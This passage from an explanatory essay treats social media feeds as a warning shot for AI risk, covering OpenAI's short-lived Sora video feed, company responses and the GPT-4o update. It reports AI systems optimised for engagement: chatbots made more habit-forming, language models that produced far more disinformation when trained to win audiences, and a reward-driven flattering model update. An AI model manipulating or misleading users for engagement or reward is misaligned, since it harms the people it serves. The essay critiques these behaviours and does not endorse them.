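In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, the friendlier chatbots were more moreish, meaning they made people want to keep using them, without being better for people. The researchers chose how friendly to make the chatbots, so the trial doesn't show a system learning to make itself more moreish. It does show that a company relying on first impressions would overestimate how much people will like a friendlier chatbot a month later.

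Competition could add to the problem. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to win over simulated audiences. In the social media simulation, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful.

### Did anyone heed the warning?

A warning shot is an early, limited harm that could alert people to a larger danger of the same kind. It works only if people notice the harm and connect it to that danger.

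Feeds have done the first of these, as Meta's settlement with the states and the European Commission's case against TikTok show. But such measures came from consumer protection and public nuisance claims and a law on online platforms. They would look much the same if recommender systems had nothing to do with AI, and a limit on teenagers' hours does not prepare anyone for a system that resists correction.

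Changes that companies make to their products don't prove that critics diagnosed the problem correctly. Shah made this point about Harris, who he thought treated each change at a technology company as vindication. A company may make the same change because the harm is real or because the public is angry. YouTube's most important correction, the move away from click-through, came in 2012, seven years before *Human Compatible*.

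Russell and Altman did connect recommender systems to the risks of advanced AI, but they were already worried about those risks. Harris and Raskin came to the connection from social media and reached a much larger audience, but it is hard to trace a particular law or safety rule for advanced AI to their 2023 essay. The clearest example of a product designed with the warning in mind comes from OpenAI.

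### OpenAI's video feed

On 30 September 2025, less than four months after Altman described feeds as misaligned AI in an essay, OpenAI launched its own feed. The Sora app let people make short AI-generated videos, put themselves and their friends in them, and scroll through other people's. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) listed "doomscrolling, addiction, isolation, and RL-sloptimized feeds" among the company's concerns. "RL" is reinforcement learning, and "slop" is slang for worthless AI-generated content.

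The company said it was "not optimizing for time spent in feed". By default, the app would favour people the user followed or interacted with, and videos likely to inspire the user to make one. Users could instruct the recommender in ordinary language, and the app would periodically ask them about their wellbeing. It would also limit how many videos teenagers saw each day. The company's only plan for making money was to charge for extra videos when demand was high, which would avoid the incentive advertising creates to keep people scrolling.

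Altman went further in *Sora 2*, writing that most users, looking back over the past six months, should feel that their lives were better for using the app. If they didn't, OpenAI would make significant changes, and if those failed it would close the app. This is a much better test than time spent, and it resembles Russell's idea of checking with people. But users would still have to guess how their lives would have gone without the app, and users whom the feed had changed might say their lives were better, as in Bob's case. Altman also said the app would help people who "truly just want to doom scroll and be angry" to do that.

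Critics pointed out that the Sora app had the same short videos, personalization and quick feedback as its rivals (The Decoder's *Sam Altman says OpenAI would shut down Sora app*). OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) listed views, likes, comments, remixes, requests to see less of something, and the user's ChatGPT history among the signals that the ranking might use. It gave no weights, so outsiders couldn't tell how different the objective was. *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, an interview published by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, offers a little evidence that the objective was different. The team said that nearly all users made a video on their first day, and that 70% did so when they came back.

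OpenAI ended the experiment before anyone could judge it. Downloads fell 45% by January, and on 24 March 2026, six days before the first users reached six months, the company said it would close the Sora app (Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026)). The app closed on 26 April. The reasons given were a shortage of computing power and a decision to focus on other products. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*, summarizing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the app had fallen from about a million users to 500,000 while costing about $1 million a day, or roughly $2 a day for each remaining user. Some staff also feared that cheap engagement videos would damage the company's brand. Neither account mentions what users had said about their lives.

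So OpenAI took the warning seriously enough to write it into a product's stated objective, but we can't tell whether the company would have kept that objective once it needed the feed to make money. Its treatment of ChatGPT is less encouraging, because it still pursued growth in daily users after learning to distrust time spent as a goal for a feed. In October 2025, the month after Sora's launch, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure ever, and it aimed to raise the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year, according to the *Times* investigation.

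### The cost of a disputed example

Feeds are a useful example for explaining AI risk because almost everyone has spent too long on one. But listeners may judge the whole argument by its most familiar part. Someone who has heard that algorithms radicalized millions of people, and then reads about the null results from the 2020 Facebook trials, could reasonably wonder what else the speaker has overstated. The Slate Star Codex reviewer noticed this problem in 2020.

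Logically, the warning about more capable AI depends little on the recommender example, and Shah doubted the feed argument while working on AI safety. But most people don't evaluate an argument premise by premise, so a speaker who leads with a doubtful example loses credibility over a point the argument doesn't need.

The example of feeds can also mislead people who accept it. The harms from feeds built up over years, and companies could change the ranking whenever they chose. These people might conclude that harm from AI will be slow and reversible, and that regulators will have time to respond. LeCun drew a similar, comforting lesson from Facebook's changes in 2019.

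The GPT-4o update may be a better illustration. OpenAI has named the reward signal that probably contributed, admitted the mistake and explained why its tests missed it, whereas most of what the public knows about Facebook's formula came from leaks. The update also involved the kind of general-purpose system whose future people are arguing about. Like feeds, though, the updated model did nothing to stop its makers from withdrawing it.
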